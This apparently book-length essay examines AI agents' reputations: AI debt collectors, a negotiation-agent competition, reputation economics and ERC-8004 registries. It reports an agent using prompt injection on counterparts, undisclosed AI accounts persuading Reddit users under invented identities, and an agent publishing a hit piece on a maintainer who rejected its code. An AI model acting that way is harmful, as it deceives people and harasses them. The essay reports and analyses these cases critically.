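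One comparison relies on a rule about small debts. The lender left nearly all debts with a remaining principal of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to AI callers permanently. Just above 300 yuan, AI callers handled about 80% of cases on the first two days of calling and 60% on the next two, and humans took over all of them on day 6. Somebody who owes 299 yuan is much like somebody who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the threshold must come almost entirely from who called. If x is the remaining principal, the effect is:

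τ = (average Y as x approaches 300 from below) − (average Y as x approaches 300 from above)

This is a regression discontinuity design, which depends on borrowers being similar on both sides of the cutoff. The researchers found no jump there in the loan and borrower characteristics they checked.

The other comparison was a randomized experiment. Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of larger debts, and the researchers studied those whose borrowers were late for the second time. AI callers handled a random half of these debts from day 2 to day 5, and then humans took over. Humans handled the other half throughout.

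| Day after the due date | Small debts: loss from leaving them to AI | Larger debts: loss from four days of AI, then humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 5 | — | 12 points |
| 10 | — | 2 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 5 points | 0.7 points |

The early figures for small debts probably understate the difference between AI and human callers, because AI callers also handled most of the cases just above the cutoff. The gap narrowed after the first month, as the AI callers kept ringing almost twice a day for a year while the humans called less often. This persistence only partly made up for the AI callers being less persuasive.

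Human callers repaired most of the damage on larger debts within days, but the last 0.8 points hardly shrank over the next eleven months. On an average late payment of 1,128 yuan, the final gap is about eight yuan, or a little over a dollar. A lender with a million such cases would lose more than a million dollars.

AI callers are also cheaper. After subtracting salaries, Choi and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between AI and human callers on small debts after about eight months. For larger debts, weighted by the money at stake, the lender still did slightly worse with AI. This calculation leaves out the costs of developing the software and of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 human callers.

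### Why a promise to a machine was worth less

Both AI and human callers tried to get the borrower to promise to pay. In the first call that a borrower answered, AI callers got a promise from about 44% of borrowers, 21 percentage points fewer than human callers did. Borrowers who had promised a human were also 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who had promised a machine.

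Human callers accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI accepted only promises to pay by the end of the same day. This difference should have made the promises to humans look worse on the day of the call, so it can't explain why borrowers kept more of them. The software also counted some promises that borrowers had not made. A research assistant read 200 transcripts and agreed with 84 of the 100 that the software had marked as promises, which suggests that the true shortfall was somewhat larger than 21 points.

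Choi and colleagues think that people may feel little moral duty towards a machine and less shame at breaking a promise to one. But the AI callers were also worse at talking. Their calls were about 31 seconds shorter, after adjusting for the time of day, and varied less in length. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on a machine than on a person in the first ten seconds, so instant dislike of the voice was not the main problem.

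Differences in calling patterns explain some of the gap. Humans made 29% more calls on day 2 and left less time between them, and the timing explains about 1.7 points of that day's nine-point gap. Early in the study, humans also called the parents and colleagues listed as borrowers' emergency contacts much more often than the AI did. From April 2022, the lender allowed no such calls before day 5. The gap through day 4 then fell from 13.3 points to 9.4 but remained large.

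Borrowers may respond better to someone they have dealt with before. In a 2015 experiment by Karlan, Morten and Zinman, which Choi and colleagues cite, text-message reminders improved repayment only when they included the name of a bank manager the borrower had already dealt with. The Chinese lender's AI callers had no previous dealings with any borrowers.

### The lender bears the damage

Four days of AI calls also affected repayment of debts that the AI had never mentioned. Among borrowers who had another monthly payment due, 60% of those called only by humans missed it, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those called first by AI. For the twelfth payment, the difference was 1.3 points.

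Borrowers could not punish the AI caller because it had no reputation or pay to lose and no other customers who might hear about it. Their continuing relationship was with the lender, so the lender lost the money. Recipients of the AI Village's unwanted emails similarly blamed Anthropic, but those angry programmers did so in public. An institution would find it much harder to notice borrowers who quietly pay a little less.

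The human callers did not have a personal following either. During the first ten days, the lender gave each case to a different person every day unless the borrower had promised to pay. Salesperson-owned loyalty therefore cannot explain why borrowers treated the lender better when people called. They seem to have judged the lender by the kind of caller it used. Every borrower in the experiment had been late once before, and humans had handled that first occasion, so some may have taken the switch to a machine as a sign that the lender now cared less about them or their debt. Choi and colleagues doubt that such a belief would last through a year of calls from people.

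To test whether any weak start does lasting harm, the researchers looked at borrowers whose first call came from a human at the weekend, when calls work less well, or from an inexperienced human caller. The weekend group paid 1.5 points less on day 2 and the inexperienced-caller group paid 1.1 points less, but both differences soon disappeared. This suggests that a poor first call alone doesn't explain the lasting harm from the AI. The comparison is imperfect because even new recruits were much better than the AI, so the researchers can't rule out that an equally bad human would have done the same harm.

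In the figures for later payments, the 1.3 points can't all be attributed to the first four days. A borrower whom AI had called first about the second late payment would usually hear from AI first about the third and fourth as well. By the twelfth payment, some borrowers had been through several rounds of AI calls and may have learned that paying late brought only a call that was easy to ignore.

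A manager who judged callers by what they collected in a week would miss all of this, as would a university that judged Wren by this year's gifts. If the avatar irritates alumni, they may give less to William & Mary in five years, when Wren has a new name or vendor. Lambert seems to have considered this risk when he started with unlikely donors, since he said a failure with them would do the university less harm. Universities that assign their best donors to the avatar could raise more this year, but they also risk losing more in later gifts.

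### Disclosure and newer callers

People respond better to a machine that offers them something they want. In a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues, *Machines vs. humans*, AI callers offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, the AI sold as well as proficient human callers, but its success rate fell by 80% (from 20% to 4%, for example) when it began by saying it was an AI. Customers also rated the caller as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although only its introduction had changed.

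Even where no law requires disclosure, a company has a commercial reason to be careful about using this result to justify hiding that a caller is an AI. The study measured a single answer given within a minute. A customer who finds out a month later can still close the account, and the debt-collection results suggest that the lender would be worse off.

Givzey's customers disclose that their officers are AI, and donors still give. This doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues, because the circumstances differ. Alumni hear about Lauren in an email from someone at Bucknell and can reply whenever they like, whereas the borrowers had to react to a strange voice on the phone. No one knows how much the same alumni would have given if they had believed their correspondent was human. A university could test this without deceiving anyone by disclosing the AI in every message and varying how prominent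 the disclosure is.

A current language model would remove some of the handicaps of the 2019 and 2021 callers, because it can follow an unusual explanation, remember the last call and suggest a payment plan. This should close most of the gap if borrowers paid less mainly because the old software handled conversation badly, but it will help much less if they paid less because a promise to a machine doesn't feel binding. Silva and colleagues found in 2024 that members of a medical journal's editorial board could not tell AI-written essays from human ones, yet marked an essay down when they believed that an AI had written it, a kind of penalty that better writing would not remove.

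The lender's upgrades to its AI callers are a small test of the same question. Between the first and fourth versions in the study, the AI callers got better at understanding speech and collected three points more by day 5. When humans took over on day 6, they collected about two points less than before, so human callers would have collected much of the extra money a day later anyway. The lasting harm did not measurably shrink. But the upgrades were modest, and the improved callers still sounded like machines.

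Choi and colleagues think it may soon be hard to tell whether a phone caller is a person or an AI, and that people may then assume every caller is an AI. If so, human callers could lose some of their advantage. For example, a human gift officer who calls a William & Mary alumnus might first have to convince him that she isn't the university's AI, Wren.

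## Negotiating agents and the track records attached to them

A lender whose machines deal badly with borrowers loses money on later payments, and a negotiator can similarly lose later business. If a buyer pushes a supplier to its lowest possible price, the supplier may serve other customers first the next year. A good negotiator gets a deal and keeps the counterpart willing to make another.

A negotiator's financial results don't always show how satisfied their counterparts were. Dolan (2026), in *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests*, describes research in which women got the same financial results as men but left their counterparts more satisfied and more eager to deal with them again. Charlotte Townsend of Cornell University led the work, which covers more than 2,000 negotiations in five studies, according to HRD's *Why people prefer negotiating with women, according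 to research*.

When an AI agent negotiates, this goodwill may go to the company that sent it or to the agent itself. Counterparts hardly need to track an agent that serves one well-known company, but they need some record of how an agent has behaved if it works for many clients. Whoever controls that record can profit from it.

### A competition between 451 agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which AI agents negotiated with each other 180,098 times. The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries. Each wrote instructions for a language model, tried them out on the sale of a used lamp, and revised them after a preliminary round of negotiations over the price of a table. They entered 451 agents across all the rounds.

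In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Every dollar one side gains on the chair is a dollar the other loses. The contracts cover several issues, so both sides can gain if each concedes on the issues it cares about less. The researchers measured how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how satisfied the counterpart was, and how many turns the conversation took.

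They also had GPT-4.5 score each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own). They then estimated:

Y(i, j) = b₀ + b₁ × Warmth(i) + b₂ × Dominance(i) + ε(i, j)

Y(i, j) is agent i's result in negotiation j, such as the points it earned. The coefficient b₁ is the difference in Y for one more point of warmth between agents with equal dominance, b₂ is the corresponding difference for dominance, and ε(i, j) is again the unexplained part.

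Warm agents claimed more value, created more and left their counterparts more satisfied, mainly because they reached deals more often. Among the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. Warmth therefore works a little like a discount, in that the agent gives up something on each deal but makes more deals. It would probably help less when walking away does little harm, for instance when a buyer has three other suppliers waiting.

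MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was told to use ruthless tactics. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. By contrast, "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it had learned to get "every drop of value". It did well for itself and left its counterparts satisfied.

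The agent "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, meaning text that another AI mistakes for an instruction. It asked its counterpart to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that it wouldn't see the answer. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% of all agents for counterpart satisfaction. Annoying a counterpart doesn't hurt such an agent in a single negotiation, but a supplier who had to deal with it every month could refuse, or learn to lie in the list.

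These results have two limits. The entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and the regression adjusts only for dominance, so the warm instructions may just have been better written. Also, AI agents gave the satisfaction ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues compared such ratings with people's and found a correlation of 0.576, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

More importantly for social capital, agents met the same opponents more than once but remembered nothing from earlier negotiations, so they could neither reward fair partners nor avoid cheats. The competition shows that an agent's manner can leave a counterpart satisfied, but not whether a satisfied counterpart would negotiate with that agent again.

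Some companies bargain repeatedly through AI. MIT Sloan names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as users of agents that handle supplier deals at scale, but doesn't report whether suppliers remember the agent or the company. Suppliers have good reason to remember the company, because it signs the contract, pays the invoice and places the next order. If Walmart switched to another vendor's agent, a supplier might prefer how the old one negotiated but would be unlikely to stop selling to Walmart. The old agent would retain little from the relationship unless its vendor had kept the record of what each supplier had been willing to accept.

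### Why cheap new names weaken reputation

Agents that trade under their own names can't rely on a principal's reputation in this way. Their clients have to ask whether the agent, or whoever runs it, has too much to lose by cheating.

An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Clients entrust a purchasing agent with $1,000 a month. If its operator is honest, he earns a 6% fee, or $60. If he cheats, he can keep $700 of one month's money. He values a dollar next month at 95 cents today, so his discount factor, β, is 0.95. Staying honest forever is then worth:

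60 + 60β + 60β² + … = 60 / (1 − β) = $1,200

If everybody recognises him after he cheats and nobody trades with him again, cheating brings $700 and honesty pays better. But suppose he can open a new identity for nothing and clients trust it at once. He takes the $700 and next month owns a business worth $1,200 again, or $1,140 in today's money. Clients can protect themselves by refusing to trade with any new identity for its first n months, which makes cheating worth:

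700 + β^(n+1) × 1,200

| After he cheats | Value of cheating once | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| He can never trade again | $700 | $1,200 |
| Free new identity, trusted at once | $1,840 | $1,200 |
| Free new identity, no trade for 16 months | $1,202 | $1,200 |
| Free new identity, no trade for 17 months | $1,177 | $1,200 |

A wait of 17 months is just enough to deter him. An entry charge of more than $640 would also work, since he could steal $700 but would give up $60 in honest earnings. Honest newcomers would have to wait or pay too, because clients can't tell them from cheats using a fresh name. Friedman and Resnick made this argument about the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They concluded that where people can change names freely, newcomers must put up with poor treatment before anyone trusts them, and that this is a real loss to society.

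An operator who is tired of the business can also sell the name. In *What's in a Name?* (1999), the economist Steven Tadelis modelled a market in which a firm's name is its only asset and customers can't see when it is sold. Good names are valuable, so people trade them, but there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy them. A customer who relies on a name's history may therefore be judging the current owner by a previous owner's work.

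### *Tempting the Agent*: a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

The example assumed that the agent always handles $1,000 a month. In practice, a better reputation brings more business, which gives the operator more to lose and also more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses a model to find out which effect is stronger.

An agent's reputation in the model has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The level, F, measures how good its ratings are. The maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports them, since a perfect score from three customers means less than the same score from 3,000. Together they determine v(F, M), the value of the business clients entrust to the agent, which is zero if either part is zero.

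In each period the agent either works honestly or cheats. If it works honestly, it also chooses the quality, q, of its service. Better service costs more now and improves its ratings later. The value of a reputation, V(F, M), is whichever of these is larger:

Cheat: (θ − s) × v(F, M) − k + β × V(reputation after cheating)

Work honestly: (f − a × s) × v(F, M) − c(q) + β × V(reputation after honest work)

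Here θ is the share of the entrusted money that a cheating agent can keep, and f is the honest fee. The stake, s, is the deposit an agent forfeits if it cheats, as a share of the business. The cost of locking up one dollar of deposit for one period is a. The fixed cost of starting again is k, and c(q) is the cost of quality. The model leaves out luck and fake reviews, so good service always improves the ratings and cheating always has the same consequences.

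Gatta and colleagues proved that V never falls when the level or the maturity rises, so reputation is an asset in the ordinary sense. But the temptation to cheat, meaning the value of cheating minus the value of honesty, can rise with reputation too. When there is no stake and reputations change very slowly, it rises if:

θ > f / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the fee on one dollar of business, collected forever. A cheat who can steal more than that from each dollar gains more from extra trust than an honest agent does.

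The table applies this result to the paper's baseline values, scaled so that a perfect reputation brings $1,000 of business per period. The agent can steal 70%, the fee is 6%, starting again costs $50, and a new identity attracts $10 of business.

| Business per period | Honest, β = 0.95 | Cheat, β = 0.95 | Honest, β = 0.90 | Cheat, β = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $240 | $101 | $120 | $95 |
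| $1,000 | $1,200 | $661 | $600 | $655 |

The patient agent is honest however large its business, while the impatient one is honest only until clients entrust it with more than about $446. Until then, nothing in its record distinguishes it from the patient agent. Gatta and colleagues link β, the measure of patience, to how often clients arrive, so an agent with infrequent work is in effect less patient. An operator who plans to close down next month would be even less patient.

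The model also compares what happens if an agent that cheats keeps its old identity with worse ratings or has to start again under a new one. Having to start again deters an agent with an established reputation more, because the old identity would have kept some of its maturity and therefore some of its customers. But it is a punishment only if clients are slow to trust the new name. This is consistent with Friedman and Resnick, who were worried about new names that are easy to get and quickly trusted.

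A stake usually helps, since it reduces what a cheat can keep. It also makes honest work less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues found that honest agents then put less effort into quality. They therefore suggest requiring a stake no larger than is needed to prevent cheating.

All of this is theory, without data from a real market, and it assumes the agent calculates profit and acts on it. A language model might refuse to steal even when stealing would be profitable. But the operator usually receives the money and can replace a model that refuses with one that doesn't.

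### How ERC-8004 identifies and rates an agent

The best-known attempt to give agents a public track record is ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can store records and run small programs. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it on 13 August 2025. Its reputation registry is a shared record of feedback on agents, filed under an identifier for each one. According to RNWY, the standard went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. RNWY is a company that offers agents an identity their owners can't transfer, so it has an interest in pointing out the standard's gaps.

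A later revision of the text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, sets out how it works:

1. Someone registers an agent, and the registry creates a token with the next free number. That number, together with the blockchain and the registry's address, identifies the agent worldwide.
2. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, description and picture and the addresses at which other programs can reach it. The owner can change this file later.
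3. Whoever owns the token owns the agent. The owner can sell the token, like any other collectible on Ethereum, or let an operator manage it.
4. After a job, the client files a score from 0 to 100 under the agent's number, and may add tags and a link to details such as proof of payment. The client can withdraw the score later, and anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the agent gave a refund.
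5. A prospective client asks the registry for the number of scores and their average, and can restrict the request to reviewers it trusts.

In this revision, a client can file feedback only if the agent's owner or operator has signed a permission. An owner can therefore avoid bad reviews by withholding permission from clients who seem unhappy. RNWY reports that in the live version anybody except the owner can file. This protects critics but makes it easier for an owner to praise his own agent from a second wallet. According to the standard itself, people can inflate scores with fake identities, and it leaves other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust.

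These arrangements matter less if few people use the registry. RNWY counted more than 24,000 registered agents in its first week on the main network. But an analysis of the registry's records, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that ordinary wallets had filed most of the feedback, that agents seldom dealt with each other, and that a few owners held many of the agents. In Coleman's terms, the registry has little closure because the reviewers have few ties to one another.

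### What a buyer of the token gets

When an owner sells the token, the whole feedback history goes with it because, as RNWY notes, the history belongs to the agent's number. The sale ends the link to the old owner's payment wallet, and the new owner has to verify his own. The model and its memory don't transfer automatically, but a separate draft Ethereum standard covers the encrypted transfer of an agent's model, memory and character. Without such a transfer, a buyer can get an agent's 400 good reviews without the model and memory the agent had when it received them.

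Owners can have honest reasons to sell an agent. RNWY mentions the sale of an AI business and corporate takeovers, and a firm that buys a competitor's agent may run it just as well. But RNWY warns that transferable identities create a market for established reputations, so a cheat can buy a trusted name instead of waiting 17 months for clients to trust a new one. It describes a scenario in which a buyer takes over a trusted agent and commits fraud before the ratings catch up. RNWY's claim that users would get no sign of the change is somewhat exaggerated, because the blockchain publicly records the sale and a careful client could look it up, though a client who sees only an average score of 95 would miss it.

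One response, proposed in *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, is to make the token impossible to transfer, so that nobody can sell a reputation to someone who didn't earn it. But an owner could still hand over the password to the wallet that holds the token. RNWY thinks this is unlikely because the wallet would also control other assets, but an owner who plans to sell from the start can keep the token in a separate wallet.

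Another proposal, ERC-8181, puts the token into an account that the token itself controls, so that no human holds it. Ethernal's *What does it mean to sell an AI agent* argues that this leaves nothing to sell. But it also explains that a competitor who offered $50,000 could still receive permission to run the agent without changing its address or reputation. That would in effect transfer custody. Truth Terminal's foundation similarly left humans holding the keys to the agent's wallets.

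### The same record with a different model behind it

An owner can also keep the token and change the model, for example by replacing an expensive model with a cheap one at the same web address. This doesn't require editing the registration file and, unlike a sale, isn't recorded on the blockchain.

In the standard's public discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a developer pointed out that an agent's signature doesn't cover its language model, even though agents behave very differently depending on the model. The reply was that services that depend on a particular model should have it verified, and that others can rely on reputation. A verifier can rerun the job and compare the results, or the agent can run on secure hardware that certifies which program produced the answer. Both methods cost money, and nobody can rerun a job on a model that its vendor has withdrawn.

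Relying on reputation is risky in negotiation, where the choice of model matters a lot. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports research that found wildly different negotiating skills among AI agents. Suppose an agent has 400 scores that average 95, and its owner then installs a model whose work deserves 60. After 40 more jobs the average is:

(400 × 95 + 40 × 60) / 440 ≈ 92

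A new client would see a score of 92 and expect excellent work. Clients could avoid this by giving recent scores more weight, but the summary function in the 2025 revision lets them select scores by reviewer and tag, not by date. They would need to read the individual entries or use a rating service that reads them.

Changing the model can also improve an agent, but the old model's bad scores stay on the agent's record for months. This gives the owner a reason to register a new agent and leave the old record behind. If clients distrust every newly registered agent, he may keep the poor model for longer than he should.

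Human firms have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. A restaurant may keep its name and good reviews after the chef leaves, but the waiters, suppliers and owner's standards usually stay. An agent with a new model may share only its number with the old one.

### Authority that grows with reputation

So far, a good record has only helped an agent attract clients, who could still check its work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, propose that a good record should also reduce the checking. Their paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, is about how people and AI agents can delegate tasks to other agents.

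They define reputation as the public history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a threshold that each client sets privately for a particular task. An agent with little trust would face limits on transaction size and mandatory oversight, while one with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, a score above a threshold could be enough for permanent access to ordinary data and tools. In areas such as healthcare, access would last only as long as the task and might need a human's approval. If an agent's score fell suddenly, the system would immediately cancel its access and that of any agents it had passed work to.

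One argument for checking an agent with a good record less closely is that checking takes time, and a client who has seen 500 good jobs may learn little from inspecting the next one. Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to behave well to protect a valuable reputation.

*Tempting the Agent* gives a reason to doubt that second argument. Higher limits increase what an agent can steal, and lighter oversight may increase the share it can get away with. An agent gets both when its reputation is at its best, which is also when the impatient agent in the table decides to cheat. Cancelling access after the score falls prevents a second theft, but not the one that lowered the score. It may also miss a change of model, since a slide from 95 to 92 over 40 jobs is gradual.

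A limit on transactions would work better if it kept the agent's total business below $446, but each client sets its own limit. Fifty cautious clients who each entrust the agent with $20 have together given it $1,000, and none of them would know the total. Somebody would have to add up what all the clients had entrusted to it, as a bank regulator adds up a bank's debts.

The proposal also turns reputation into power more directly than any of the earlier cases. A fundraising agent that wanted money for another cause would have to persuade its donors again, and some would refuse, whereas an agent with permission to move money or read files can do so without persuading anyone. Under a power penalty, such an agent would lose points with every promotion.

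*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) would also give reputable agents more access to data and tools, but it would keep a separate record for each type of work. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, and a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. The debugging record doesn't count, so the job goes to an agent with 30 audits that human experts have checked. Separate records stop an agent from using a reputation for one kind of work to gain authority over another. A skilled auditor could still misuse what it finds, because its record measures competence and gives little evidence of its motives.

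*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents own their "reputation capital" and use it as security for loans. Ordinary security protects a lender because the lender can sell it, but a defaulter's ruined reputation is worthless. The threat of losing its reputation deters an agent from defaulting only if the agent can't easily start again. Xu also wants agents to have identities that don't depend on any human sponsor, so there might be no principal for the lender to sue.

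A client who wants to grant authority gradually could treat a new owner or a new model as a newcomer, with low limits until it builds its own record. The public record would show when an owner sold the token. A change of model is harder to detect, and an owner who expects to lose privileges by disclosing it has a good reason not to. The client would therefore have to require proof of which model did the work before raising any limits.

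## Advocacy under an agent's own name and under invented ones

Advocacy requires less of its audience than trade does. Someone who changes her mind about teachers' pay after reading a stranger's comment doesn't hand over money or passwords, and she can judge the argument without knowing who wrote it. She may still care who wrote it, especially if the argument relies on an experience the writer claims to have had. In 2025, moderators of an online forum revealed that AI accounts had been winning arguments there under invented human identities. A year later, an agent that was open about being an AI attacked a volunteer programmer by name.

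### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the project as the first large field experiment on how persuasive language models are.

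The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, they also saw another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's history. Community-style replies came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the software wrote 16 drafts, a model picked the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

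| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Share of expert users it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 98% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 96% |
| Community style | 9% | 5–14% | 75% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% | — |

Experts here are regular commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

The published counts vary. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that the researchers disclosed 34 accounts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the public archive, which holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The success rates in the table cover only 478 posts, because the researchers dropped 583 others that had since been deleted.

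Many replies came with an invented life story. The identities mentioned in the moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the archived comments and found that 43% claimed an identity and 65% appealed to personal experience, while only 4% cited formal credentials. The accounts therefore sought readers' trust as witnesses far more often than as experts. Earlier studies of the forum had found that most human replies make no claim to authority.

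The accounts also earned more than 10,000 points of karma, or about 300 each, and the known delta totals range from 6 to 12 per account. The karma and deltas probably did little to help the accounts win arguments, since the archive's comments are spread over 1,515 threads and the accounts rarely returned to the same one. But karma stays with an account, so the researchers could have used the accounts to campaign for any cause in another Reddit forum. The AI Village's o1 had its Reddit account suspended before its karma was of any use.

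### What the deltas can and cannot show

Random assignment makes the comparison between the three kinds of reply the most reliable part of the experiment. Replies written with a rough idea of who the poster was succeeded about one percentage point more often, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Replies that imitated the forum's past winners succeeded half as often, but they also came from a different model, so the style may not be the cause.

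The comparison with humans is weaker. The human baseline includes comments typed in a minute, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16. Deletion also removed more than half of the posts from the sample. If people tend to delete posts when the discussion is unproductive, the remaining posts would make any commenter look more persuasive, and it is unclear from the draft whether the human baseline also excluded deleted posts. Still, dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives 8%, well over twice the human rate, so deletion is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The researchers also checked that the AI accounts had not succeeded simply by replying quickly.

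Alpert and Adams suggest that some of the posters may also have been bots, which the researchers could not rule out. A delta is also weak evidence of persuasion, because a poster loses nothing by awarding one and nobody asked the posters a month later what they thought.

The biggest gap in the evidence on standing is that the researchers didn't randomly assign the life stories. To measure the stories' effect, the researchers would have needed to post the same arguments with and without an invented past and compare the deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed can't fill this gap because they studied the wording of the comments, not which ones succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that AI replies, personas included, did well on this forum, but not how much the personas helped.

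According to the draft, no user ever voiced a suspicion that the comments came from an AI. But users with doubts may have kept quiet for fear of breaking the forum's Rule 3, since the moderators had to reassure users when they announced the experiment that the rule did not forbid discussing the fake accounts. Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts by the time the moderators published their list.

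### How the forum, Reddit and the university reacted

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, and on 26 April they told their users. They said they would have refused permission, because the forum bans undisclosed AI and its members come to argue with people. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments approved by the ethics committee to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

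The committee, uneasy from the start, gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told a model that the users had consented. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but maintained that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit banned all the accounts and announced legal demands, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers then decided not to publish.

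The university's view that the experiment did little harm overlooks the forum, though it makes some sense if harm means trauma to individual posters. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. One reader commented there that he changes his mind online only because he senses he is talking to a person, and that nobody could persuade him if bots were common. A real survivor of violence who posts on the forum now may first have to convince readers that she exists. The researchers used up trust that other people had built, whereas the Chinese lender at least lost its own money when its AI callers annoyed borrowers.

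### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun, which also went by MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change meant to make the code faster. The task was labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, had written it up as practice for beginners, although making the change himself would have been quicker. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent, so Shambaugh closed the request.

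Rathbun replied with a link to its blog, where a post dated 11 February attacked Shambaugh by name. *When Bots Byte Back* reports that the agent had looked up his coding history and personal information, and that it accused him of discrimination, insecurity and gatekeeping. It kept posting about the dispute, according to jmason.ie (2026). Matt Mullenweg's *Misaligned PRs* reports that it later apologised.

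Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, added that the maintainers would not have accepted the change anyway, because the gain in speed depended too much on the particular machine. One of his readers replied that he could have avoided the dispute by giving that reason at the start. That may be true, but the maintainers reached that conclusion only in later discussion, and volunteers adopted the rule about humans partly to avoid assessing every AI submission.

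Someone who claimed to run Rathbun later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, this person said the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a new program for running AI agents, and had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

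It isn't certain that the agent decided on the attack by itself. An OpenClaw agent has a file describing its personality, which both the operator and the agent can edit. The operator might have told Rathbun to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Alternatively, the default instructions to be helpful and resourceful and to have opinions might have been enough to prompt the attack after a refusal. Shambaugh thought the difference hardly mattered, because in either case one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people without being traced. The difference does hardly matter to the victims, but only the second explanation would make this a case of an agent using its public voice for ends its principal had not set, and an anonymous statement isn't enough to establish which explanation is right.

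### A blog, a name and nobody to complain to

Rathbun's complaint could spread because the agent had a permanent name, an account where programmers work, and a blog that anyone could link to or find by searching for Shambaugh. An ordinary chatbot's complaint would have stayed in one user's chat window. Rathbun probably had few readers until the dispute brought them. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his own version of events or the discussion of the code. This is only his impression, and some of those commenters may simply have thought that code should be judged on its quality. Still, it suggests that an unknown agent can win people over if they read its version first.

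Shambaugh also worried about how other programs would interpret the post, for example if an employer used one to look him up. Within days, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the incident containing AI-invented quotations attributed to him. It withdrew the article and admitted the error.

The Zurich accounts' standing depended on people believing they were human, so they lost it as soon as people learned the truth. Rathbun had never pretended to be a person and could not lose its standing that way. A law requiring bots to identify themselves would have dealt with the Zurich deception but would not have helped Shambaugh, who needed somebody to hold responsible for Rathbun and at first had nobody. The forum's moderators could hold a university with an ethics committee responsible for the fake accounts, even though the researchers' names stayed secret.

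The ease of creating new names is also more dangerous in advocacy than in trade. Clients can protect themselves by making newcomers wait for business, but readers have no comparable defence, because an attack can do its damage on the day it appears. Rathbun's operator could have dropped the name afterwards and started another agent with a clean record, an option Shambaugh doesn't have with his own name.

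Neither audience can have been attached to a particular model. The Zurich replies came from a mixture of models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Rathbun's operator changed models while keeping the agent's name.

### Whether it matters who is speaking

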